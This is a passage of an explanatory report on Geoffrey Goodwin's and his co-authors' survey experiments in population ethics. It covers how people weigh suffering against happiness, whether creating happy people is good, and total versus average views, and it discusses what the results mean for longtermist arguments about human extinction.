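# Geoffrey Goodwin's research on population ethics and human extinction

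## Who Goodwin is, and the questions behind the research

Geoffrey P. Goodwin is a moral psychologist and professor of psychology at the University of Pennsylvania. Some of his recent research is on population ethics, the study of how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. Philosophers have worked on the subject since the 1970s and 1980s, often relying on their own intuitions. Goodwin and several co-authors instead asked members of the public whether a world with more happy people in it is a better world, how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering, and how bad it would be if humanity died out. The answers are relevant to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it.

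Goodwin studied psychology and philosophy at the University of Queensland and received his doctorate in cognitive psychology from Princeton in 2006. According to an older biography, his mentor there was Philip Johnson-Laird, who studies human reasoning, and he stayed for two years as a postdoctoral fellow with the social psychologist John Darley. Goodwin's University of Pennsylvania profile lists publications with both men, including a 2008 study with Darley of whether people treat moral claims as objective. In 2014, he argued with Jared Piazza and Paul Rozin that moral character matters most when people form an impression of somebody. His work closest to the subject of this report is a 2020 paper with Hanne Watkins, which reports that people who reflect on the sacrifices of past generations feel more obligation towards future generations.

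Goodwin says his broad goal is to understand the psychological processes that underlie people's moral judgments and reasoning. A web search found no public statements by him on longtermism or AI.

The most relevant earlier paper here is *Valuing different human lives* (Goodwin and Landy, 2014). It started from the observation that people readily affirm that all human lives have equal value, yet tend to put the young ahead of the old when not everyone can live. In its first three studies, people treated individuals as more equal (though not completely equal) in their right not to be harmed or killed than in their claim to be aided or saved. Age had a large and systematic effect on whom people chose to save. Moral psychologists had mostly studied judgments about which acts are right. When Goodwin's later co-authors looked for earlier psychology on value judgments about outcomes, they named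 this paper as the exception. Such judgments, which philosophers call "axiological", rank one state of the world above another and leave open which act is right. For example, somebody can think it better that one person dies than that five do, and still think it wrong to push the one off a footbridge to save the five.

### How the collaboration arose

The plan for a survey of population ethics came from Althaus, who proposed in *Descriptive population ethics and its relevance for cause prioritization* to measure how people trade happiness against suffering by giving them thought experiments. He wanted to survey effective altruists, people who try to work out where their money and time do the most good. He thought the results could help them decide how much effort to put into preventing extinction and how much into preventing futures full of suffering. The essay thanked the psychologist Lucius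 Caviola for comments and invited potential collaborators to contact Althaus. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), an effective altruist grantmaker, recommended $50,000 towards a two-year postdoctoral position for Caviola at Harvard, where he planned to study the psychology of effective altruism and longtermism.

The paper that followed, *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), appeared online in the journal *Cognition* in November 2021. The other two authors are Goodwin and Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They do not explain how Goodwin came to join. According to their credit statement, Caviola conceived the project and wrote the first draft, and he and Althaus collected and analysed the data. Goodwin and the other three all planned the studies, interpreted the results and worked on the manuscript.

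Effective Altruism Funds and the Center on Long-Term Risk funded the research. Althaus worked at the Center, which is concerned with preventing extreme suffering in the future. Both funders have an interest in the subject, but they may not favor the same answer, since a public that weighs suffering very heavily would suit different priorities from one that prizes large happy populations. The authors also posted their data, materials and analysis code publicly. The Global Priorities Institute later listed the article as its Working Paper No. 3-2024. The series also took papers by outside scholars, according to the institute's *History of GPI*, so the listing does not make Goodwin a member.

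In *The psychology of population ethics*, an online announcement of the paper, Caviola told a reader that the main goal was descriptive and that working out the ethical implications would take a separate project, ideally led by philosophers. The findings are therefore about what the participants believe and don't show what Goodwin himself thinks is right.

### The terms of population ethics

Caviola and colleagues begin by asking whether a world has improved if it goes from 1 billion happy and 1.5 billion unhappy people to 3 billion happy and 2 billion unhappy people forty years later. (The figures roughly follow the numbers of people outside and inside extreme poverty in 1950 and 1990, although many poor people are happy and many people who aren't poor are unhappy.) A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering the same weight, would say it has improved, because the balance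 rises from minus 0.5 billion to plus 1 billion if every life is equally intense. A strict negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, would say it has not, because there are half a billion more unhappy people.

In this literature, welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it. The experiments measure it more narrowly, as only happiness and suffering. Van Gogh may well have experienced more suffering than happiness, but many people would still call his life worth living because of what he painted.

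Even someone who has settled how to weigh suffering must decide how the number of people affects how good a population is. On the total view, a population is better if it has more welfare in total, while on the average view it is better if it has more welfare per person. Three small worlds show how much the two views differ.

| World | People | Happiness of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
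| A | 10 | +80 | 800 | 80 |
| B | 30 | +40 | 1,200 | 40 |
| C | 1,000 | +1 | 1,000 | 1 |

On the total view, B is the best of the three and A is the worst. On the average view, A is the best and C is the worst. Each view has an implication that most people find hard to accept. The total view ranks C above A, even though everyone in C has a life barely worth living. It also implies that a large enough population of such lives is better than a smaller population, however happy the smaller one is. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the book that set the terms of the modern debate.

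The average view implies the sadistic conclusion, that adding unhappy people can be better than adding happy ones. Adding one person at −10 to world A lowers the average from 80 to about 72, while adding ten people at +40 instead lowers it to 60. The average view therefore implies that creating the one unhappy person is better than creating the ten happy ones.

Some philosophers reject an assumption behind this arithmetic, that creating a happy person adds any value. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". John Broome calls the second half of that thought the intuition of neutrality, which holds that adding a person with a happy life makes the world neither better nor worse. One argument for it starts from the premise that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. A person who never exists is not there to be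 worse off, so existing cannot be better for that person than not existing. Creating the person therefore does not make the outcome better.

Taken at face value, the same argument implies that creating someone whose life is nothing but misery is neutral, and hardly anyone accepts that. This leads to the asymmetry, the view that adding an unhappy person is bad while adding a happy person is neutral. The view fits many philosophers' intuitions, but defending it requires explaining why a bad life counts against creating someone when a good life does not count in favour.

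### What the nine experiments share

The number of participants in the paper's abstract is 5,776, but the recruitment figures for the separate experiments add up to 4,776, and the analyses cover 4,191 people after exclusions. All were in the United States. Eight of the nine samples came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the ninth came from Prolific, a similar service. Participants earned 35 to 45 cents, and the average age ranged from 33 to 40 across the samples. The samples are respectable for this sort of psychology, but they cannot show what people outside the United States think.

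Participants read about imaginary worlds and judged them. In the three experiments on weighing suffering against happiness, they stated what percentage of people (or of each person's time) would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world. In the other six, they answered on a 7-point scale on which 4 meant that the two options were equally good or that the participant had no preference. Some questions were about a world's overall value, some about which civilization would be better, and some about which one the participant would prefer to come into existence. Caviola and colleagues treat these as measures of the same thing but admit that they may not be.

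Six of the nine experiments used a happiness scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. Zero was a state that feels neither good nor bad, and +1 was only slightly better. The scale lets researchers build worlds with exact totals and averages, which ordinary descriptions of good and bad lives do not allow. The researchers concede that happiness may not really come in such units. Some participants also misunderstood the scale. In one experiment, 159 of 622 recruits gave the wrong answer when asked how someone at level 0 would feel, and 96 of those thought the person would be extremely unhappy. The researchers excluded everyone who answered wrongly from the main analysis, then ran it again with all participants and found the same pattern.

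Another difficulty is that people asked to imagine a population of ten billion think of real-world problems such as crowding and famine. The instructions in three of the experiments on population size therefore ruled out overpopulation and resource depletion and supplied several Earth-like planets. Participants had to say whether they accepted this, and some still mentioned crowding in their comments. The researchers registered their predictions in advance for seven of the nine experiments. The exceptions were the two on adding a new person to the world, which matter most for the first step of the longtermist argument.

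### The longtermist argument

Caviola and colleagues connect their questions to a body of writing that includes Nick Bostrom's article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019) and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). These works differ in detail, and not every longtermist needs every step below. The case for putting extinction first, however, usually relies on something like these four premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

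1. Creating happy people is good.
2. The value of creating them keeps growing with their number.
3. The future will probably hold more good than bad.
4. Extinction is therefore far worse than the deaths it causes, and preventing it, from AI among other causes, deserves top priority.

A simple calculation shows how much the first premise matters. Suppose 8 billion people are alive when humanity ends, and 800 billion equally happy people would have lived afterwards. On the total view, the deaths make up at most about one per cent of the loss. For someone who accepts the intuition of neutrality, the deaths are the entire loss, because the absence of the 800 billion doesn't count. Such a person might still care a great deal about the future, but would rather improve the lives of those who will exist anyway.

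Some philosophers have claimed that the asymmetry even makes extinction look desirable, because future unhappy lives would count against humanity's survival and future happy lives would not count for it. Mogensen replies in *Do not go gentle* that this argument misunderstands the kind of neutrality involved.

Premise 2 is easy to overlook because it follows from the total view, on which the 800-billionth happy person adds as much value as the first. On other views, the value of an extra person shrinks as the population grows, so 800 billion people might be worth little more than the first few billion. The choice between these views matters a lot in practice. Thornley, in *Critical-set views, biographical identity, and the long term*, argues for the total view and adds that anyone who moves towards it should also put more effort into making sure humanity survives.

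The third premise combines a forecast with a value judgment. Althaus separates the two with a pair of ratios. The first is how much good a person expects the future to contain for each unit of bad, and the second is how much good that person thinks it takes to make up for a unit of bad. Survival is worth having when the first ratio exceeds the second. Two people who expect the same future can therefore disagree about whether humanity should last. If both expect twice as much happiness as suffering, and one weighs the two equally, that person values the future at 2 − 1 = +1. If the other thinks suffering counts three times as much, that person values it at 2 − 3 = −1, and a longer future makes things worse.

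Premise 4 does not follow from the other three. Even if extinction would be an enormous loss, where the next dollar should go also depends on how likely extinction is, how much anyone can do to prevent it and how many people are already trying. Althaus notes that even an optimist who gives suffering no extra weight might do better by raising the chance of the very best futures than by preventing extinction. Still, ordinary people can accept or reject the claim that extinction is uniquely bad without considering these questions, and Goodwin helped to ask them about it directly in a second project. It began as a working paper by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, and appeared in *Scientific Reports* in February 2026.

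## How people weigh suffering against happiness, and whether they think creating people is good

In three experiments, Studies 1a to 1c, Caviola and colleagues tried to measure how much weight people give to suffering. They asked how much of a world has to be happy for it to be better than no world.

### How much happiness makes up for suffering

The 474 participants in Study 1a each imagined one of two worlds. In one, each of 1,000 people always felt either something like falling in love or something like being tortured. In the other, everyone felt extremely happy some of the time and extremely unhappy the rest of the time. Participants then filled in the percentage of happy people, or of happy time, that would make the world "overall positive rather than negative". The average answer was 76% for people and 75% for time, a ratio of about 3 to 1 between happiness and unhappiness.

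That ratio does not show that people give suffering extra weight, because they may have thought that torture feels worse than falling in love feels good. Someone who thought torture was three times as intense would ask for 75% even if they weighed equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally.

In Study 1b (356 participants), the researchers therefore introduced the scale from −100 to +100 and varied whether the happy and unhappy people felt their emotions mildly or extremely. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows roughly what someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would need if "mild" meant 1 and "extreme" meant 100.

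| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | As a ratio | Equal weighing, if mild = 1 and extreme = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 to 1 | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 to 1 | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 4.5 to 1 | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1.6 to 1 | 1% |

Participants paid some attention to intensity, since they asked for the highest proportion of happy people when happiness was mild and suffering was extreme, but far less than the scale would require. On the assumed numbers, it takes 100 mildly happy people to offset one extremely unhappy person, so about 99% of people would have to be happy, but participants said 82%. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, one happy person in 101, or about 1%, would have been enough, and they asked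 for 62%.

The researchers never fixed "mild" at 1, so participants may have imagined something much stronger. Still, no value for "mild" would lead someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally to give both answers, because a person like that who needs 82% in one case would need only 18% in the reverse case. The four averages fit together fairly well if suffering counts nearly three times as much as happiness and an extreme feeling is less than twice as intense as a mild one. Alternatively, participants may have done no multiplying and just wanted a clear majority of people to be happy.

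Caviola and colleagues also predicted that people would demand a higher ratio when both feelings were extreme than when both were mild. The averages were consistent with this, at 72% for extreme feelings and 65% for mild ones. The difference was statistically significant on an ordinary test but narrowly missed the threshold after correction for multiple comparisons.

The researchers designed Study 1c to separate how intense people think suffering is from how much they think it matters. They made all the feelings mild and told the 278 participants that the happy and unhappy experiences were equally intense, and that everyone in the imagined world would regard an hour of one followed by an hour of the other as neutral. The average answer was now 62% for people and 60% for time, or roughly 1.5 to 1.

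Most of the drop from Study 1a probably comes from the switch to mild feelings. Participants in Study 1b had asked for only 65% when both feelings were mild, so the assurance of equal intensity seems to have lowered the average by three or four points. It may have had a bigger effect on how many people weighed happiness and suffering equally. The most common answer in Study 1c was 51%, the smallest whole number at which someone who weighs them equally would call the world positive. In total, 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, compared with under 20% in the mild version of Study 1b.

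According to the instructions in the time version of Study 1c, a person who is happy 55% of the time would consider their life good. The average participant still thought that a person needed to be happy 60% of the time before it was better for them to exist. Caviola and colleagues reply that this is not a contradiction, since a moral judgment about a life can differ from the judgment of the person living it.

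They say these results show that people weigh suffering more than happiness, although they add that a substantial proportion of participants weighed the two equally. An anonymous evaluator for The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes expert evaluations of research, objected to this way of reporting averages because an average of different moral positions "does not represent any actual person's view" (quoted in Reinstein, *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*). The Unjournal released two evaluations of the paper in July 2025. Bruers, Treich and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, describe one evaluator as rating the paper highly and the other as moderately favorable.

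The complaint is fair for Study 1c. If 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, the rest must have averaged about 67%, a ratio of 2 to 1. Over a third of the sample gave suffering no extra weight and most of the others gave it about double weight, which is a more accurate description than saying that people believe in a ratio of 1.5 to 1.

### Whether adding a person makes a world better

Study 2a tested the first longtermist premise, that creating happy people is good. Studies 1a to 1c cannot test it because the size of the population never changes. In Study 2a, 157 participants imagined a world of one million people at the neutral level of 0. They rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person at +100 and, on a separate page, one more at −100.

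Someone who accepts the intuition of neutrality should answer 4, the midpoint of the 7-point scale, for the happy person. The average answer was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy person. These are 1.06 and 0.92 points from the midpoint, and the difference between the two distances is small enough to be due to chance. Caviola and colleagues had expected the unhappy person to affect the ratings more. Participants even thought that adding a person at level 0 made the world slightly better (4.23).

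People asked about adding both a happy person and an unhappy person may try to keep their answers consistent, so in Study 2b, with 369 participants, the researchers asked each participant about only one. They also varied the starting population between nobody and 10 billion people at happiness level 0. Adding the happy person raised the rating of the empty world by 1.64 points, and adding the unhappy person lowered it by 1.62. In the populated world, the happy person raised the rating by 0.74 points and the unhappy person lowered it by 0.86. Both effects were about twice as large in the empty world, perhaps because its first inhabitant determines its average happiness. Only seven recruits said that a question made no sense to them or that they didn't know the answer.

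A reader of *The psychology of population ethics* doubted that participants were thinking only about the new person. The reader argued that people asked about adding a life tend to think also of the parents and society, who benefit from a happy child. Caviola replied that the pattern was the same for an empty world, where nobody else could benefit, but allowed that a differently worded question might give different results.

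The choice of +100 and −100 is a more serious limitation. Hardly any real person is at either extreme, and anyone else in the imagined world was at 0. As Caviola and colleagues acknowledge, the results do not show what people would think of a new person who was only as happy as everyone else, or less happy.

The anonymous evaluator also doubted null results from samples that were too small. This matters because the claim that people treat happy and unhappy additions symmetrically depends on the researchers' failure to find a difference. They preregistered neither study, and they chose the sample sizes by rough approximation instead of a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

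In Study 2a, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects runs from the unhappy person mattering about 0.1 points more to the happy person mattering about 0.4 points more. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the unhappy person would have mattered about 0.5 points more if suffering had counted 1.5 times as much as happiness, as it did on average in Study 1c. An asymmetry that large is therefore unlikely, assuming that each point on the rating scale stands for the same amount of value, though the sample was too small to rule out a slight one.

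### Earlier evidence on the asymmetry

The economist Spears (2019) had already tested the asymmetry in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* with a more familiar kind of case, a happy couple with two children who were deciding whether to conceive a third. Participants read a list of possible facts and said whether each one was a moral reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. One fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that the child's life would be full of suffering and not worth living. The other facts, such as the child's talent for sports, were included to help people understand an unusual task.

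Nearly three-quarters of participants said both the good life and the bad life were relevant. Only about 15% gave the answers that fit the strict asymmetry.

A weaker version of the asymmetry holds that a good life counts in favour of having a child, but less than a bad life counts against. Spears found some signs of this in a further experiment, where each participant learned where the child's life would fall on a ladder from 0 to 10. People were more likely to see a good life as a reason to have the child the better it was, and a bad life as a reason not to the worse it was, but the first likelihood rose less steeply. Spears warns against reading much into the difference, since people may not treat the ladder's steps as equal.

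People were also more likely to give the asymmetric pattern of answers if they saw the good life before the bad one. This order effect appeared mainly among people who had scored low on a short test of whether someone stops to check a tempting wrong answer. Spears thinks that some people feel drawn to the asymmetry and give it up when they reflect.

Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors invalidate the study and that people can easily misinterpret their own intuitions about such cases. Spears (2023), in *Reply to Aaron*, answers that how people respond to the asymmetry is an empirical question. One obvious confound is that a happy child might make the rest of the family happier. Spears had tested for this by telling some participants that everyone except the child would be equally well off either way, and their answers did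 not change.

Spears asked about reasons for a decision, whereas Caviola and colleagues asked whether a world was better. The two approaches have different problems, but under both, most people or the average person counted a happy new life as good. This makes it less likely that the rejection of neutrality in Studies 2a and 2b resulted from the wording.

### Why the two sets of results conflict

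The results of Studies 1a to 1c, in which people weighed suffering more heavily than happiness, are hard to reconcile with those of Studies 2a and 2b, in which they weighed the two equally. Suppose an empty world is filled with 60 people at +100 and 40 people at −100. If each happy person adds as much value as each unhappy person takes away, the filled world is better than the empty one by the value of 20 happy people. But the average participant in Study 1b wanted 72% of people to be happy before a world of such extremes was better than no world, and by that standard this world, at 60%, is worse than none.

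Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge the final state of a population differently from a change to it. When people look at a whole world, they may ask whether its mix of happiness and misery is acceptable, and a world where two people in five are in agony is not. When they consider adding one person, they may ask only whether that person's life is good. The researchers say that someone could consistently hold both views, but doing so requires rejecting the total view, which says that the value of a world is the sum of what each person adds to it.

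Stijn Bruers, the evaluator who rated the paper highly, has a simpler explanation. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Bruers (2025) calls the results seemingly contradictory and says the paper overlooks one way to reconcile them. The researchers always asked what it would take for a world to be overall positive. If they had asked what it would take for a world to be overall negative, people might have answered that 72% would have to be unhappy. Worlds with between 28% and 72% happy people would then count as neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. That would mean people weigh happiness and suffering equally, which would remove the conflict with Studies 2a and 2b.

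Nobody seems to have tried this, and Reinstein found no follow-up studies when he searched. The existing data cannot settle the matter because every participant in Studies 1a to 1c answered the version of the question that used the word "positive". Bruers's explanation does fit the strange result in Study 1b, where people wanted 62% of the population to be extremely happy to offset mild unhappiness. People who hesitate to call any world positive without a clear majority of happy people would answer this way. The claim that the public gives suffering extra weight should therefore remain tentative until someone asks the question both ways.

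Bruers also has only "weak confidence" in the finding that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because people's answers may depend on which other populations they could choose. For example, someone who says that adding a happy person is good might change their mind after learning that this view leads towards the repugnant conclusion.

### The hundred-to-one ratio

People demand far more happiness when they have to create the world themselves. In a pilot study, Caviola and colleagues asked 172 participants how many generally happy people a new world would need, alongside 10 people who generally suffer, before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. This figure comes from the supplementary materials. In the article, the researchers say only that people asked for higher ratios when they had to push a button, and that the question's framing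 may partly explain this.

Caviola and colleagues describe an even smaller study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, which had similar results. Its 14 participants could press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and all but one said that no number of happy people would change their mind.

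Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, offers two explanations for the jump to 100 to 1. People may follow rules against causing harm once they have to act, or they may feel more empathy for the sufferers once they are responsible for them. Contestabile is inclined to doubt the first explanation because participants named a number, and someone following a strict rule against causing suffering would have refused at any ratio.

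The answer format could matter too. A ratio of 3 to 1 is 75% and 100 to 1 is 99%, so a large difference in ratios is a modest difference in percentages. The pilot also let participants write any number, and it did not tell them that the happiness was as intense as the suffering.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* infers much more from the figure. It presents 100 to 1 as what people thought "on average", although it is a median, and concludes that people seem to hold a rather strong asymmetry about creating new worlds, and that they might feel the same about settling space. This is part of a broader argument that governments would give priority to preventing vast numbers of miserable lives if they represented their citizens' views. That argument relies mainly on people's stronger reactions to large unhappy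 populations.

The inference is a stretch because the question combined a value judgment with a decision to act, and Caviola and colleagues found a much lower ratio when they asked only for the value judgment. Somebody can think that a world with three happy people for every unhappy one is better than no world at all and still not want to create it. The Center for Reducing Suffering has a point if the issue is what the public would authorise, since people would have to decide to settle other planets.

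### What this means for the longtermist premises

The evidence supports the first premise, that creating happy people is good, fairly well. The average participant agreed with it in both experiments that tested it directly, and most of Spears's participants thought that a child's future happiness was a reason to have the child. But Caviola and colleagues raise the possibility that people think it good to create a happy person without thinking that anyone has to. This would not contradict the premise, but it would make it harder to persuade the public that they ought to make sacrifices so that future people can exist.

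The third premise, that the future will probably hold more good than bad, depends partly on how much suffering weighs relative to happiness, and the choice of ratio makes a big difference. Contestabile applied ratios between 1.5 and 3 to a worldwide survey from 2005 to 2011, in which people rated their own lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Contestabile counted scores above 5 as happiness and scores below 5 as suffering, and concluded that suffering made up 59% of the weighted total.

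With equal weights, the same figures give about 1.5 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Happiness and suffering in the world therefore roughly balance at the ratio from Study 1c, while suffering clearly outweighs happiness at the ratio from Study 1a. These figures assume that a score below 5 means a life with more suffering than happiness. The philosopher William MacAskill disputes that assumption, and if he is right, the balance is better than the figures suggest.

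The survey describes the present, whereas the premise is about the future. Under the two-ratio test in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, someone who expects ten times as much happiness as suffering could accept any of the average ratios from Studies 1a to 1c and still want humanity to survive. If the same person required 100 times as much happiness as suffering, they would have to conclude that the future is not worth having.

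## Whether people care about total or average happiness

Studies 2a and 2b could not show whether people care about total or average happiness, because adding a person at +100 raises both when everyone else is at 0. Caviola and colleagues separated the two in Studies 3a to 3d. The results are relevant to the second longtermist premise, that the value of creating happy people keeps growing with their number.

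### Ten times as many people

Study 3a (789 participants) varied population size while keeping average happiness fixed. Participants read about pairs of civilizations that would last for millions of years, one with ten times as many people as the other. Everyone in both civilizations was happy in one version of the study and unhappy in the other. Participants rated which civilization they would prefer to come into existence, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). All of them then answered the same questions about civilizations whose inhabitants had neutral lives.

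| Lives | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |

Someone who held the average view would answer 4 every time, since both civilizations have the same average. The total view fits the answers about thousands fairly well, as people wanted more happy people and fewer unhappy people about equally strongly. It fits the answers about billions badly, because participants slightly preferred a civilization of 1 billion happy people to one of 10 billion. Their aversion to the larger unhappy civilization became stronger. The researchers call this pattern "asymmetric scope sensitivity", and the Center for Reducing Suffering bases its argument about the public's priorities mainly on it.

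The neutral civilizations complicate that argument. People's ratings of the larger population also fell as the populations grew when nobody in them was happy or unhappy, so part of the trend in the other two rows is probably a dislike of very large populations in general. Subtracting the neutral ratings gives a rough correction, which is not in the paper. Happiness then always increases the appeal of the larger population, by 0.47 points at the thousands and 0.23 at the billions, while unhappiness reduces it by 1.61 and 1.16. By this measure, the aversion to larger unhappy populations doesn't grow with size, but it is still several times stronger than the attraction to larger happy ones. The researchers also found a clear difference when they controlled for the neutral ratings statistically.

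Participants may have disliked large populations because they worried about crowding, even though they were told to ignore it. The median ideal size they gave for a happy civilization was 1.5 million people (1 million in the paper's discussion section). For an unhappy civilization the median was 100, and the researchers do not know why it wasn't zero. They suggest that some people may value humanity's continued existence apart from anyone's welfare.

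*Making people happy or making happy people?* (Spears, 2017) found a similar imbalance. In one study, participants ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. According to Caviola and colleagues' summary, 69% thought the smaller population was better when lives were bad, but only 35% thought the larger one was better when lives were good, and 46% when lives were excellent. Only 12% were indifferent to size. In three other studies, participants chose between smaller, richer populations and larger, poorer ones, and they valued both size and average income. Spears concluded that many people, though not all, could prefer a larger population with good lives if this lowered the average little or not at all. Some participants also mentioned overpopulation in their comments, so the study has the same weakness as Study 3a.

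### The same total, divided differently

Study 3b (825 participants) kept total happiness fixed instead. One civilization had 4,000 people at +60 and the other had 6,000 at +40, so each had 240,000 units of happiness. Someone who cared only about the total would answer 4, but the average answer was 2.28, a clear preference for the smaller and happier civilization. When the levels were negative, people preferred 6,000 at −40 to 4,000 at −60 about as strongly. Replacing the thousands with millions or billions made no noticeable difference.

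Only 47% of participants said that the totals were equal when asked directly, and over a third gave the happiness of a single person, 60 or 40, as the total for the whole civilization. Someone who made that mistake would choose the 4,000 people even if they cared only about total happiness. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only those who answered every question about averages and totals correctly, and found the same pattern.

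That is reassuring, but the smaller group had at most about 250 people, because only 35% of participants in the happy version and 26% in the unhappy version could calculate the first civilization's total. Participants also answered these questions after making their choice, so their answers can't show whether anyone had thought about the totals while choosing.

### When the total and the average conflict

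In Study 3c, 461 participants compared two civilizations. One always had 1,000 people with happiness of +100 each, a total of 100,000. The other had far more people, who were less happy. Participants rated which would be better, from 1 (definitely the smaller civilization) to 7 (definitely the larger one). The researchers told half of them to follow their first gut reaction and the other half to think "long and hard".

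| Larger civilization | Total happiness | Multiple of the smaller civilization's total | Rating on gut reaction | Rating on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 9 million | 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 7 million | 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 5 million | 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 50 million | 500 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 50 billion | 500,000 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

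Participants accepted a drop in happiness from +100 to +90 in exchange for a hundred times as many people. At +70 they were about indifferent on average, and at +50 they preferred the smaller, happier population of 1,000. Multiplying the population at +50 by ten thousand raised the ratings by less than 0.3 points.

Participants disagreed a lot at +70, though the average doesn't show it. Their answers were slightly more spread out than if they had chosen each of the seven points equally often. Many must have had a clear preference one way or the other, and few can have been indifferent.

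Caviola and colleagues suggest that people require a minimum average, somewhere above 50, and that no number of extra people can make up for falling below it. But participants may have been unable to grasp how much bigger a billion is than 100,000. The researchers point out that +90 is easy to judge because it is close to the maximum of +100, whereas a total of 9 million has no maximum to compare it with.

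Misreading the scale could also create an apparent minimum. Many of the excluded recruits took level 0 to mean extreme unhappiness. Someone who reads the scale that way would see +50 as neutral, and a billion neutral lives have no value even on the total view. Other participants may have made the same mistake and still passed the researchers' check, because the correct answer repeated the wording of the instructions.

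The repugnant conclusion is about lives barely worth living, near +1. Study 3c did not test it directly, because a life at +50 is halfway to the greatest bliss imaginable. The researchers extrapolate that people who reject a billion lives at +50 would probably reject any number at +1. This is plausible, since lives at +1 are much worse, but no participant considered such lives or a population larger than a billion.

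### Adding miserable people to a miserable world

In Study 3d (482 participants), some participants compared a civilization of 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with a civilization of 2,000 people, half at −100 and half at −90. On the total view, the larger civilization is much worse (−190,000 versus −100,000), but on the average view it is slightly better (−95 versus −100).

Participants slightly preferred the larger civilization, and the table shows that this preference was stronger when the extra people suffered less. A rating of 1 means that the civilization with the better average happiness is much better, and 7 means that the one with the better total happiness is much better.

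| Level of the extra 1,000 people | Average with them | Total with them | Rating on gut reaction | Rating on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −55 | −110,000 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| −50 | −75 | −150,000 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| −90 | −95 | −190,000 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

This resembles the sadistic conclusion, because in both, extra suffering counts as an improvement if it raises the average. But participants did not endorse the sadistic conclusion itself, since the alternative in Study 3d was to add nobody rather than to add happy people.

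Other participants faced the same choice, but with happy people. They tended to prefer a civilization of 1,000 people at +100 to one that also had another 1,000 people at +10, even though the researchers had told them that lives at +10 were worth living. A dislike of inequality might explain some of this, since everyone in the smaller civilization is equally happy, although the instructions said that the two groups in the larger one would never meet. But a dislike of inequality cannot explain the choices about suffering, where people preferred the unequal civilization to the one in which everybody was equally miserable.

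The answers changed when the researchers asked the question in general terms. Participants in the unhappy version rated how good or bad it is for new people to come into existence if their lives are not worth living but they are less unhappy than the current average. The mean rating was 3.31, on the bad side of the midpoint of 4. After favouring the better average in the specific cases, 35% gave an answer to the general question that fits the total view.

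One reason may be that the specific cases never mentioned adding people, so participants may have judged each civilization as a whole, as they may have done in Studies 1a to 1c. Some may even have asked themselves which civilization would be less awful to live in, which doesn't depend on how many people live there. Caviola and colleagues similarly suggest that people may imagine a whole population's happiness and suffering as if it were spread over one person's life.

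The researchers take the general answers as a sign that people don't accept the average view as a principle. It is less clear which answer people would keep if someone pointed out the conflict. *Concrete Over Abstract* (Schoenegger and Grodeck, 2022) studied such conflicts with 543 participants, who endorsed principles of population ethics and then judged cases that might contradict them. Judging by the title, participants tended to keep their judgments about cases over the principles. If so, the general answer in Study 3d may not be people's more settled view.

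### How much reflection changed

In both experiments, people who had to reflect gave answers somewhat closer to the total view. In Study 3c, the average rating across the five choices rose from about 3.4 to 3.9 for happy populations and from about 3.7 to 4.0 for unhappy ones. Whether people had to reflect accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers. In Study 3d, the average rose from 3.33 to 3.91 for happy populations and from 2.73 to 3.03 for unhappy ones, but the difference for unhappy populations was small enough to be due to chance.

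The instruction to reflect warned people not to follow their first reaction blindly, which might have pushed their ratings towards the middle of the scale. But that can't be the whole explanation, because when the larger civilization in Study 3c was at +90, the gut ratings already favored the total view, and reflection moved them further from the middle.

Caviola and colleagues do not claim that the total view is more rational. In Study 3c, participants could read the averages directly but had to multiply to get the totals, so reflection may only have given them time to do the arithmetic. If the description had supplied the totals instead, people might have focused on those at first.

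### Whether the answers express moral views

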